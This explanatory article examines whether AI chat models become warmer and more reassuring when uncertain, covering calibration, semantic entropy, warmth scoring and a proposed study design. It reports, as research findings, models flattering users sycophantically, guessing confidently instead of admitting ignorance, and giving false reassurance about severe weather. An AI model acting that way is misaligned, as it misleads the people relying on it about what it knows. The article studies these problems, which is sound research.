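# Do language models become warmer and more reassuring when they are uncertain?

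## What does the question mean, and why might tone and uncertainty be linked?

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that developers have trained further to hold a conversation. People ask these assistants about their health, money and marriages, and the replies often include sympathy and encouragement. The replies also vary a good deal in how likely they are to be right. The question is whether replies become warmer and more reassuring when the model is less confident or the user's question is less clear.

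Direct evidence is scarce. Some researchers have measured how warm replies are and others have measured how confident models are, but no known study has measured both for the same replies, question by question. Most findings cover only one part of the possible connection between uncertainty and warmth, such as whether a model's wording reflects its confidence or whether the people who rate replies prefer comforting ones to candid ones, so even a well-supported finding may not answer the whole question.

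### Four replies to one message

Suppose a user tells an assistant that her left hand has been tingling on and off for a week. She is frightened and wants to know what is wrong. Here are four invented replies.

| Name | Wording | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reply | "You have a compressed nerve in your wrist. Wear a splint at night." | A verdict |
| Hedged reply | "It might be a compressed nerve in your wrist. Perhaps a splint at night would help." | A verdict, with hedges |
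| Kind admission | "I'm sorry, a week of this must be wearing you down. I don't know what is causing it, and I can't tell from a description. A doctor can test the nerve." | Warmth and an admission of ignorance |
| Comforting reply | "That sounds really frightening, and of course you're worried. Be gentle with yourself tonight. It's going to be okay." | Warmth, including reassurance |

A verdict is the answer or judgement that the user asked for, and a reply without one is non-committal. The kind admission and the comforting reply are both warm and non-committal. A reader of the kind admission knows that she has not had an answer, but she may mistake the comforting reply for one.

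The ingredients can be combined in other ways too. The plain reply could open with sympathy and keep the same verdict, or the kind admission could drop its sympathy and become "Cause unknown, see a doctor." So it helps to define each ingredient separately.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, define a model's warmth as the degree to which its output leads people to infer good intentions, friendliness and sociability. A model can be warm by this definition whether or not it feels anything. They associate warmth with features such as expressions of empathy, validating language, an informal register and the inclusive "we".

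Reassurance is the part of warmth that tells the user that things are or will be all right. An earlier version of the same study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the instructions for rewriting replies in a warmer style, which list reassurance alongside empathy, validation and gentle comfort. Grouping them is reasonable if the aim is to make a model sound kind, but less reasonable for this question, because "It's going to be okay" can turn out to be false in a way that "That sounds really frightening" cannot.

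Medical researchers have worried about this for longer. Belton, Birkinshaw and Pincus (2022), in *Patient-centered consultations for persons with musculoskeletal conditions*, use the term "generic reassurance" for bare optimism such as "trust me, you will be fine". Patients valued the caring tone but found the optimism patronising, and it often proved wrong. "Cognitive reassurance" means explaining the likely course of the condition and the options. *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?* compared reactions to different versions of a consultation. Some participants felt more reassured by the doctor who disclosed more uncertainty, though others found the disclosure worrying.

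A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "perhaps", and a booster is one that strengthens it, such as "definitely". An admission of ignorance is more explicit than a hedge: *Communication of Diagnostic Uncertainty in Primary Care*, a review of research on family doctors, classes "I don't know" as a direct expression of uncertainty and "maybe" or "might" as indirect ones. Hedges are a poor gauge of doubt. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, point out that people also hedge out of politeness, especially towards someone of higher status. A colleague who says you "might have misunderstood" a paragraph may be quite sure that you did. Even when people mean to convey a probability, "possible" can mean anything from 17% to 89%.

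### What it means for a model to be unsure

Here, a model is uncertain when it does not strongly favour one answer. Researchers measure this uncertainty from the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, or by asking the same question many times and seeing how much the answers vary. Entropy measures how spread out the answers are, and it is zero when the model gives the same answer every time.

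The measurement does not take the wording of the reply into account, so a model can sound certain even when its measured uncertainty is high. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong, and expressed no doubt about any of them.

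Calibration is agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A calibrated model is right about 45 times in 100 when its confidence is 45%. Faithful expression is agreement between the confidence the words convey and the confidence researchers measure. The plain reply is faithful if the model names a compressed nerve nearly every time, but not if it would have named a vitamin deficiency on a second attempt and anxiety on a third.

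A model's confidence can be low for several reasons. In the birthday example, the question is clear but the model doesn't know the answer. In the tingling hand example, the message doesn't say which fingers tingle, or whether it happens at night or while she types, so even a neurologist couldn't settle on a cause from it. More training data can usually fill in missing knowledge, as Ulmer and colleagues note, but it can't supply details the user left out.

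*The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) divides uncertainty by source into input ambiguity, knowledge gaps and decoding randomness, which is the chance involved in how a model picks its words. To isolate knowledge gaps, one puts the same question to several slightly retrained versions of a model, groups the answers by meaning and measures how far the versions disagree. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) defines input uncertainty more broadly, to include incomplete and garbled questions as well as ambiguous ones. In practice the sources overlap, and a wide spread of answers does not by itself show which are responsible. The source matters because the honest response to missing knowledge is "I don't know", while an unclear question usually calls for a clarifying question.

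The user's uncertainty, as in "I think it's my heart, but I'm not sure," is separate from the model's. It can still affect measurements of the model's uncertainty, since Ulmer and colleagues cite work in which the user's uncertainty influenced the model's. Fear is also distinct from uncertainty, because a user can be terrified and entirely certain of what she has.

### Where a model gets its tone

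Developers build a chat model in stages, and a link between warmth and uncertainty could enter at any of them.

In pretraining, a model learns the patterns in a large body of text, in the simplest case by predicting each word from the words before it. Kalai and colleagues prove that this stage leads to errors even if the text contains none, because some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The model also learns how people talk to each other. People who want to seem kind soften hard truths and tell white lies, so Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warm wording and evasion may occur together in the training text.

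The next stage is fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model further on a smaller set of example conversations and the model picks up their style. Researchers have deliberately fine-tuned models to be warmer, and these models made more mistakes, although *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes that empathy is to blame.

After that, developers usually train on human preferences. Raters see two replies to the same message and choose the better one. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then adjusts the chat model so that its replies earn higher scores. The chat model drifts towards whatever the raters like, even when they like it for bad reasons. If they like agreement, the model becomes sycophantic, meaning that its replies shift towards what the user believes or wants to hear. If they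 tend to reject replies that say "I don't know", the model admits ignorance less often.

The tests that developers use to compare models also reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues observe that most of these tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A model therefore scores better on average by guessing whenever its guess has any chance of being right. For example, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns zero.

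The argument about test scores is a good explanation of why a kind admission of uncertainty might be rare, but it doesn't yet explain why models would offer comfort. When DeepSeek-V3 didn't know the answer, it guessed a date, which isn't a warm response. Perhaps bluffing is rewarded mainly when someone can check the answer, and models respond more softly when nobody can. This is a conjecture that doesn't follow from the argument about test scores.

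### Three accounts, and the possibility of no link

According to the substitution account, a model offers warmth when it should admit ignorance. Doctors sometimes do something similar. *Diagnostic uncertainty in primary care* (Cox, Miller and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 16 studies of family medicine. In one, actors posing as patients told doctors that they were worried about "something serious" and secretly recorded the conversations. The doctors often reassured them, and expressions such as "I don't know" were the least frequent response. In another study, based on interviews with 11 New Zealand doctors, some doctors gave patients with back pain a specific diagnosis that they could not establish, partly to reassure them. The comparison is imperfect because the doctors in the recordings offered reassurance, explanation and action but seldom empathy, so their response was much narrower than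 warmth.

If the substitution account is right, a model asked about the tingling hand should give the plain reply less often and the comforting reply more often as its confidence falls, while the kind admission stays rare. Among low-confidence replies, the warmest should contain the fewest admissions of uncertainty.

Models do give milder versions of the comforting reply. In *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments* (2026), four models were asked for moral judgements, and three of them more often gave perspectives and gentle suggestions without an explicit judgement. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, included a category for replies that take no stance, such as those that only validate the user's emotions. But the lack of a judgement is weak evidence of low confidence. The models that Li and colleagues tested often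 withheld criticism from the user that they had readily given when the same text seemed to concern a stranger.

On the more charitable signal account, warmth or softness is an accurate sign that the model is unsure, much as a change in a friend's voice might be. If so, the hedged reply and the kind admission should become more common as confidence falls, and the comforting reply should appear mainly where the model gives inconsistent answers. A reader who saw only a reply's tone could then guess better than chance whether to trust its content.

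Both accounts predict that warmth rises as confidence falls, so finding such a rise would not decide between them. They differ on whether admissions of uncertainty rise too, and on what the frightened user takes away. If she reads "It's going to be okay" as "a model has looked at this and it is harmless", the signal has failed, even if warmth does track uncertainty statistically. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, counts "deliberately vague or non-committal answers" as a breach of honesty when they are meant to placate people. It does allow Claude to choose, out of compassion, what to emphasise. The kind admission easily meets that standard, but the comforting reply probably does not.

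On the common-cause account, warmth and doubt can rise together without either causing the other. Frightened people may write short, vague messages, in which the fear draws sympathy and the vagueness lowers the model's confidence. There is decent evidence that fear draws sympathy. Li and colleagues kept a user's text fixed and changed only what the model learned about the user's recent mood. For most models, sadness, loneliness or distress made the replies less critical and often more evasive. Whether distressed users also lower a model's confidence is a separate question. If the account is right, removing the fear from the message about the tingling hand should make comforting replies rare, while the model's answers vary as much as before. Adding the same fear to a question the model can easily answer should add sympathy to an otherwise plain reply.

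Finally, there may be no link. Developers want warmth as a general trait. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described the default style of its models as "warm, empathetic, and helpful", and Askell and colleagues hope for "warmth and care" from Claude. If training makes a model equally friendly in all its replies, sympathetic phrases should be as common around a confident answer as around a guess, and all four replies to the frightened user should open in much the same way. Reassurance could even be more common when the model is confident, because "It's going to be okay" is the correct answer when a symptom is clearly harmless.

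## How can one test whether warmth rises as confidence falls?

To choose between these accounts, a researcher needs to measure how confident the model was and how warm its reply is. There are several ways to measure each, and all have faults. Some faults only add noise, but others are more serious because they would make warm replies look uncertain, or uncertain replies look warm, even if the two were unrelated.

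### Measuring confidence

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. On a multiple-choice question, these probabilities give a simple measure of confidence. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rescaled the probabilities of the permitted answers to add up to one, then used the rescaled probability of the model's chosen answer.

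Confidence is harder to measure in free text, because a model can be unsure of its wording while being sure of its answer. A sympathetic reply might open with "I'm so sorry", "That sounds hard" or "Oh no", and the model divides its probability among them. A blunt verdict leaves less room for variation, so averaging the probabilities of every token could make warm replies look less confident just because of their style. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, add that syntax and the length of the prompt and reply can skew these probabilities. Companies also don't always release the full probabilities. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, requested the five most likely candidates for each token, and GPT-5.4 returned only one.

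An easier method is to ask the model to rate its confidence, say from 0 to 10. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, these ratings barely correlated with the token probabilities across questions, and approval or criticism in the prompt raised the ratings. In an experiment that varies the user's mood, an emotional message might therefore change the rating without changing the probability the model assigns to its answer.

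A researcher can estimate a model's confidence without relying on self-report by sampling several answers to the same question, grouping them by meaning, and counting how many fall into the same group. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) did this with 16 samples per question. On 1,500 factual questions, a right answer had about an 83% chance of scoring higher than a wrong one, compared with 50% for random scores. The figure was 56% for stated confidence and 60% for the probability the model gave to "true" when asked to check its own answer. Both of those measures clustered near certainty.

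Matta and colleagues discarded refusals before counting, which would be a mistake here. Suppose a model replies "I don't know" twelve times out of 16 and gives the same date the other four times. Without the refusals, all four remaining answers agree, and the model appears completely confident.

Semantic entropy uses the same groups but takes the whole spread of answers into account. The formula is

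H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

where p₁ is the share of samples in the first group, p₂ the share in the second, and so on. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. Suppose a model answers the question about the tingling hand ten times, and its only two answers are a compressed nerve and a vitamin deficiency.

| Split of 10 samples | Calculation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | −(1 × log₂ 1) | 0 bits |
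| 7–3 | −(0.7 × log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 × log₂ 0.3) = 0.36 + 0.52 | 0.88 bits |
| 5–5 | −(0.5 × log₂ 0.5 + 0.5 × log₂ 0.5) = 0.5 + 0.5 | 1 bit |

Entropy rises steeply once a few answers differ, so a 7–3 split scores almost as high as an even one. With more than two distinct answers, entropy can exceed one bit, and ten different answers give 3.32 bits.

Ten samples may be too few to detect a model's uncertainty. If a model gives a different answer one time in ten, all ten samples will agree about 35% of the time (0.9^10), giving a measured entropy of zero. In a study of whether uncertain models give way more easily when a user disagrees, Guo and colleagues drew 100 samples per question from most of their models.

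The grouping rule can also make entropy a misleading measure of confidence. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) groups two replies together only if each implies the other. That rule separates "It's a compressed nerve" from "It's a compressed nerve, and you're going to be fine", because the first doesn't imply the second. If a model adds comfort to only some of its replies, its entropy therefore rises even if its verdict stays the same. Entropy can also be misleadingly low, because ten comforting replies that contain no verdict might all land in one group, and the model would look certain even though it never answered the question.

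The researcher can avoid both errors by measuring confidence separately. They first ask the model many times for a bare answer ("Name the most likely cause in three words") and compute entropy from those answers alone. They then measure warmth in an ordinary reply from a fresh conversation.

A better-known weakness of entropy is that a model can repeat the same wrong answer every time. Pawar and colleagues found that, depending on the dataset, all the samples fell into one group for 39% to 99% of the questions on which models hallucinated. *The Confidence Manifold* reports that entropy hardly separated right from wrong answers on a test of common misconceptions. This is a problem for detecting errors, but it matters little here. A model that repeats a myth ten times out of ten is confident, and the substitution account predicts that it will state the myth plainly.

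Pawar and colleagues found that when all the sampled answers fell into one group, token-level uncertainty was still typically higher for hallucinated answers than for sound ones on six of seven datasets. Token probabilities therefore seem to reflect some uncertainty even when every sample agrees. A careful study would report both sample agreement and token-level uncertainty, and would take the token probabilities from the answer alone so that sympathetic phrasing can't affect them.

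### Measuring warmth

In *HUMT DUMT*, Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025) score warmth by comparing how likely a text is to come from warm speakers and from cold ones. They put "The friend said" before the first 300 characters of a reply and use GPT-2, an older language model, to calculate the probability of the combined text. They repeat this for the other warm speakers (a lover, a mentor and an idol) and for the cold ones (a stranger, an enemy, an examiner and a dictator). The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the warm total to the cold total, so a positive score means that the text suits the warm speakers better.

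Four students who knew the project labelled samples of model output and web text to validate the method. They agreed moderately well about warmth, and the texts most of them called warm had higher scores on average.

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* reports a later test that was much less favourable to the warmth score, in which people rated the empathy of different replies to the same question. When one reply was empathetic and the other was short and neutral, the warmth score matched the human ordering in only about 12% of pairs. For example, "Just OK." scored 0.187, while a sympathetic reply that ended with an offer to listen scored 0.091.

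Cheng and colleagues didn't design the score to measure empathy, and a friend may well say "Just OK." more often than an examiner does. Length also seems to be part of the problem, since the longest of the eight replies in that small comparison had the lowest score. The score rose for all three models that the same study trained to be warmer, so it may work for averages over many replies, but it is a poor choice for comparing a short confident reply with a long uncertain one. It also ignores everything after the first 300 characters, where a closing "It's going to be okay" would often appear.

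Many researchers instead use EPITOME, a scheme for rating empathy in written text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes its three parts: emotional reactions (expressing warmth or concern), interpretations (showing understanding of what the person is going through) and explorations (asking to learn more). Each part gets a score from 0 to 2, which an automatic classifier can assign, as in *RE-LLM* (2026).

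Of the three parts, emotional reactions come closest to warmth as defined here. Adding up all three would be risky, because a clarifying question such as "Which fingers tingle, and when?" could earn points for exploration. Such a question is often the honest response to a vague message, so the total might rise with vagueness even if the replies were no warmer.

Emotional reactions, the part of the scheme closest to warmth, are also hard to score consistently. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), three experts applied the scheme and agreed well only about explorations. Trained psychology students agreed more in *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026), but there too agreement was lowest for emotional reactions.

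Warmth is defined by what readers infer, so human ratings are the obvious standard. But people use rating scales differently. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat* reports that even when people's absolute ratings differ, they tend to agree on which of two replies to the same question is more empathetic. This is a good reason to collect comparisons.

Untrained raters can also miss when a kind reply endorses the user's view of events. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such endorsement from soothing. "You must be exhausted" soothes the user, whereas "Your sister was completely out of line" also takes the user's side. Untrained raters noticed only 60% of the endorsements that two clinically trained raters had both marked.

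A language model can also do the rating. In Kumar and colleagues' comparison, a model judge agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. But model judges are less reliable when the replies are similar. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat*, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the human ordering at least 98% of the time when comparing an empathetic reply with a terse one. When the two replies had similar length and advice, agreement fell to 57% and 60%, although this count treated near-ties as disagreements. Any effect of uncertainty on tone is probably subtle, so a study should plan for the lower figures.

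None of these measures isolates reassurance. One of the questions that Kumar and colleagues tested is how much "emotional support" a reply provides, with offers of reassurance and expressions of concern as examples, so "It's going to be okay" and "That sounds really frightening" would count equally. The coding scheme in *Position* (2025), a paper about overcautious health replies, is more useful because it has separate tags for direct reassurance, for acknowledging that a risk is low and for refusing to answer.

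To check reassurance against the facts, Fadurudeen (2026), in *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, asked an assistant built on Claude for guidance in 69 cases where an official US weather alert was active, without showing it the alert. With a neutral prompt, 26 of the 69 replies described calm conditions or said there was no immediate threat, though none explicitly denied that an alert existed. Across all versions of the assistant, there were 57 such false reassurances, and an automatic search for telltale phrases missed 53 of them.

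The exact rates may be unreliable because Fadurudeen built the assistant, labelled every reply himself, and settled on the final categories after a first round of labelling. He also didn't measure confidence, and a model that can't see an alert may be quite sure that the weather is fine. But his results are a good reason not to measure reassurance by counting phrases such as "don't worry", since a dry statement about the wind can also reassure. A study of this question should therefore label reassurance separately from warmth, sentence by sentence, and record whether it was true wherever someone can check.

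### How pooled averages can mislead

A researcher could measure confidence and warmth perfectly and still reach the wrong conclusion if a third factor affects both. Suppose the researcher collects 200 replies, half to calm users and half to distressed users, and scores each reply's warmth from 1 to 7.

| Users | Confident replies | Unsure replies | Warmth of every reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 80 | 20 | 2 |
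| Distressed | 20 | 80 | 6 |

The average warmth of the confident replies is (80 × 2 + 20 × 6) ÷ 100 = 2.8. For the unsure replies it is (20 × 2 + 80 × 6) ÷ 100 = 5.2. The correlation between being unsure and being warm is 0.6, which most researchers would consider strong. But calm users get a warmth of 2 and distressed users get a 6 whether the model is confident or unsure, so the user's mood accounts for the entire gap.

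Pooling replies to calm and distressed users can also hide a real effect. Suppose unsure replies really are one point warmer, so that calm users get a warmth score of 2 from confident replies and 3 from unsure ones, while distressed users get 6 and 7. Suppose also that distressed users ask easier questions, so they get 80% of the confident replies and 20% of the unsure ones. The confident replies then average 5.2 and the unsure ones 3.8, so uncertainty appears to make models colder.

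The user's mood may affect a model's tone. Li and colleagues found that most models became less critical when they learned that the user was lonely or distressed, although a less critical reply isn't necessarily a warmer one. The effect of mood on confidence is less clear. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat* reports that adding an emotional sentence to medical reasoning questions lowered accuracy in five of six model versions. Accuracy isn't the same as confidence, but this is enough reason to control for the user's mood in the test.

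### A design that would settle the matter

No known study has used the design below, but most of its components exist.

The researcher starts with a few hundred emotionally neutral questions, ranging from facts that every model states correctly to the birthdays of obscure academics. Each question has a clear wording and a vague one. For example, "How many minutes should I boil a medium egg, straight from the fridge, for a runny yolk?" becomes "How long do I cook an egg?"

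Each question also needs a second clear wording with the same meaning. Matta and colleagues found that rephrasing a question shifted the agreement between samples by an average of 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the second wording, a researcher couldn't tell whether an apparent effect of vagueness was just an effect of rewording. The researcher also has to measure entropy for each message, because difficulty is an unreliable stand-in for confidence. In 31% of cases in the same study, the model's answers agreed more on a two-step question than on its second step alone, even though the second step is logically easier.

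A new study should vary the user's mood independently of the other factors. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat* does this by adding one sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence before or after a question and leaving the question itself unchanged. The position of the sentence affected some of its results, so the new study should randomize the position. With 300 questions, three wordings and three moods (none, distressed and happy), each model would receive 2,700 different messages.

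Few replies to neutral questions, such as how to boil an egg, contain any warmth, however unsure the model is. If models become warmer mainly when nobody can check the answer, a test of trivia questions would not detect this. A second batch should therefore consist of questions that call for a verdict but have no answer key. The posts that Li and colleagues used, in which people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, would suit this batch. The verdict is yes or no, so its entropy is easy to calculate.

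The researcher masks hedges and admissions of ignorance before anyone scores warmth, because tentative language can itself sound friendly. If unsure models hedge more and raters hear hedges as warmth, warmth scores will rise with uncertainty even if the model adds no sympathy. Cheng and colleagues give an example from earlier research in which "Maybe it's Lilongwe?" counts as more human-like than a flat statement of Malawi's capital, and their measure of human-like tone correlates with warmth.

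*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) shows how to handle hedges. It replaces words such as "might" and "perhaps" with neutral or confident ones, leaves the rest of the text unchanged, and checks that the length stays the same. When a response admits uncertainty, the researcher should replace the whole clause with a blank. The researcher should also decide in advance which apologies to remove. The apology in "I'm sorry, but I can't tell" is part of the admission and should be removed, but the one in "I'm sorry, this must be wearing you down" expresses sympathy and should be kept.

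A regression then estimates the separate contribution of each factor:

warmth = question baseline + model baseline + b × entropy + c × mood + d × vagueness + error

The coefficient b is the change in warmth for each extra bit of entropy when mood and wording stay the same. The model baseline controls for the possibility that chatty models may also have learned fewer facts. The question baseline controls for topic. Cheng and colleagues found more human-like replies to requests for life advice than to coding questions, and life advice probably has fewer settled answers too. With a baseline for every question, b depends on comparisons between answers to the same question, for instance from a model that has learned a birthday and one that hasn't.

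Chi and colleagues used a similar model, with a baseline for each post. They found that replies to people who were venting endorsed the user's view more than replies to people who wanted advice, by 0.31 standard deviations. Adjusting for length, topic, negative emotion and conflict reduced the gap to 0.23.

Researchers should run the same regression twice more, once with reassurance as the outcome and once with admissions of ignorance. The accounts predict different results for these regressions.

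| Account | Warmth as entropy rises, with mood fixed | Admissions as entropy rises | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Rises | Stay rare or fall | Among high-entropy replies, the warmest contain the fewest admissions |
| Signal | Rises | Rise, along with hedges | Readers can guess entropy from tone alone, on new questions and in every mood |
| Common cause | No change | No firm prediction | Distress raises warmth even at zero entropy, and the link returns in real conversations |
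| No link | No change | No firm prediction | Real conversations show no link either |

The experiment alone can't distinguish the common-cause account from the absence of any link, because it breaks the usual connection between a user's mood and the clarity of their message. Researchers would also need to examine real conversations to see whether distressed people write vaguer messages and get less confident answers. The results could also vary by topic. A model might offer comfort instead of an answer on personal matters, but readily admit ignorance when asked about birthdays.

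Reply length could bias the results. *Agentic Large Language Models* mentions that people tend to rate longer replies as more empathetic, whatever they contain. An unsure model may write more because it lists several possibilities. Adding length to the regression would remove that bias. But if uncertainty leads a model to add three sentences of comfort, the extra length is part of the effect, and the adjustment would remove some of that too. It is sensible to report b with and without this adjustment.

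Researchers should keep refusals and clarifying questions in the data as separate outcomes. When Fadurudeen asked a model only how to prepare in a named place, it asked what he was preparing for in all 69 alert cases. Its rates of false reassurance and useful guidance were therefore both zero. Reporting only the warmth of the remaining replies would hide this kind of change.

Model judges have their own biases. A judge may rate a neutral reply as sympathetic if its input includes a frightened message, and it may give higher scores to replies in its own style if it wrote them. Chi and colleagues used two judges, neither of which had written any of the replies. Showing the judges only the masked reply would also help, as would comparing their scores with human ratings on pairs of similar length.

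Finally, a value of b near zero would not by itself show that there is no link. Entropy estimated from a handful of samples is noisy, and this noise usually pulls b towards zero. The researcher should decide beforehand what size of effect would be too small to matter, perhaps 0.2 points of warmth per bit on a seven-point scale, and conclude that there is no link only if the data rule out any larger effect.

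## Do a model's words show how sure it is?

It helps to know whether a model's explicit wording follows its confidence before asking whether its tone does. If hedges and admissions of ignorance barely change as confidence falls, warmth may be the only thing that does, and the user with the tingling hand would have to infer the model's doubt from its sympathy. It may also be that nothing changes, and a guess reads just like a well-founded answer.

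Language models may give few explicit warnings that they are unsure. Ulmer and colleagues describe a March 2025 test in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* asked chatbots to identify news articles from short extracts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its replies and never declined to answer.

### Calibrated words can still be unfaithful

Calibration compares confidence with accuracy, whereas faithful expression compares wording with measured confidence. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, score the faithfulness of a statement as

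F = 1 − |D − C|

where D is how confident the words sound to a reader and C is the measured confidence, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

Suppose that readers take "probably" to mean 70%, and that a model attaches "probably" to all ten of its answers.

| Questions | Measured confidence | Right answers | Confidence conveyed | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 easy ones | 1.0 | 5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
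| 5 hard ones | 0.4 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Seven of the ten answers are right, so the word "probably" is perfectly calibrated, and so is the measured confidence. But the wording is too weak for every easy question and too strong for every hard one, and a reader can't tell which questions are which. Wording can also be perfectly faithful but badly calibrated, as when a model repeats a myth in every sample and calls it "definitely" true.

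Faithful expression matters more here because the question is whether models become warmer when they are uncertain, not when they are wrong. Many researchers compare wording with accuracy instead, because accuracy is easier to check. Their results are still useful because models tend to be wrong more often when they are unsure, but the evidence is indirect.

### Models seldom volunteer their doubts

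To score hedges, a researcher has to know how confident they sound to people. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, had language models write answers at five levels of confidence and paid crowdworkers to rate how confident 10,000 of them sounded, from 0 to 100. A small model trained on some of the ratings could predict the rest with a typical error of about seven points. That figure makes the model look more accurate than it is, because Tao and colleagues first discarded three-quarters of the 50,000 ratings, including those far from the average for their confidence level.

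They then used the small model to score replies to SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions. The table gives the chance that a right answer sounds more confident than a wrong one. It would be 50% if wording were unrelated to correctness.

| Model | Plain question | Told to hedge when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 53% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50% | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | 51% | 70% |
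| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62% | 82% |
| GPT-5 mini | 76% | 81% |

When the first three models answer a plain question, their wording gives the reader almost no information about how sure they are. Tao and colleagues learned more by sampling Qwen3-235B repeatedly and measuring how well its answers agreed, which let them tell right answers from wrong ones 75% of the time. They conclude that models have a sense of their own uncertainty but need an explicit instruction to express it. The results for Qwen and Claude support this, but the instruction made hardly any difference to GPT-5.

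The percentages also combine hedges with refusals, because Tao and colleagues counted "I don't know" as zero confidence. GPT-5 mini's good result could therefore come largely from declining to answer, which would help users but wouldn't show that its hedges are informative.

The plain-question column is more relevant because people who ask about a tingling hand don't usually tell the model to hedge. Its results suggest that users of several models would see little difference in stated confidence between a sound answer and a bad guess. One likely reason is that human raters and reward models tend to give hedged answers lower scores.

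### One hedge is much like another

Models might use hedges consistently but in their own way. If a model said "perhaps" whenever it was 90% sure, a reader who knew this could still tell how sure it was. Liu and Cohan tested this idea with 13 models and 11 datasets in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026). They told each model to answer succinctly and to use at most one hedge per sentence when it was unsure. For each sentence, they sampled more answers to the same question and calculated the share that didn't contradict it. The average share across all of a model's sentences containing "perhaps" is the confidence that the word represents for that model. Sentences without a hedge formed a separate category.

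Average measured confidence was similar across different hedges. Liu and Cohan divided the standard deviation of these averages by their mean and got values from 0.08 for two Gemini 3 models to 0.29 for Llama 3.1 8B. With a mean of 0.8, a value of 0.08 would correspond to a standard deviation of only about six percentage points. The questions don't explain this similarity, because measured confidence generally ranged from 0 to 1 within a single task.

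A reader can learn something about how sure a model is from whether it hedges, but not much from whether it chooses "perhaps" or "probably". Between datasets, the models' rankings of their hedges had an average correlation of 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.88 for Qwen3-32B. When Liu and Cohan left out the sentences without hedges, the correlations fell to 0.39 and 0.27, so most of the consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging.

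The same hedge also meant different things in different tasks. Predicting GPT-5's confidence in new sentences from a hedge's average gave a typical error of 0.11 within a dataset and 0.26 between datasets. Larger models were more consistent, but no better at distinguishing one hedge from another. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) inserted "possibly" or "certainly" into factual statements and found that small models didn't respond to the difference, while larger ones began to adjust their confidence to the word.

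Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, are more optimistic. They collected human ratings of 115 expressions of uncertainty, prompted models to use such expressions, and scored the replies using those ratings. GPT-4o's wording predicted its errors better than semantic entropy did on a set of science questions, but did worse than chance on primary-school mathematics. Duan and colleagues then gave each expression a new value based on how often the model was right when using it. With these values, a single reply predicted errors about as well as methods that need many samples.

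This is compatible with Liu and Cohan's results. A rough signal is enough to predict errors better than chance, especially when someone has fitted the values to the model. But ordinary users don't have those values, so they will read "possible" in the usual way, although models often use it when they are much surer than a person would be.

### Putting a known probability into words

A model might fail to express its confidence because it can't gauge that confidence, or because it is bad at choosing words for a probability. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) isolated the choice of words by giving nine models the probabilities. Each prompt contained 100 numbers, presented as one forecasting system's estimates of the chance of an event such as a flood or a cancer diagnosis. The model had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from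 "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how uncertain the forecast was. A model scores high if it consistently uses stronger phrases for higher values, and scores lower if it leaves some of the phrases unused.

GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 for describing likelihood and always chose the same phrase for the same numbers. Its phrases came close to the ranges that experts recommend. Most of the other models did much worse. For describing uncertainty, GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37, and no model scored above 0.40. Nearly all of them kept to the middle of the scale, with phrases such as "somewhat certain" and "somewhat uncertain". Stating the key statistics in the prompt didn't help, which suggests that the arithmetic wasn't the obstacle.

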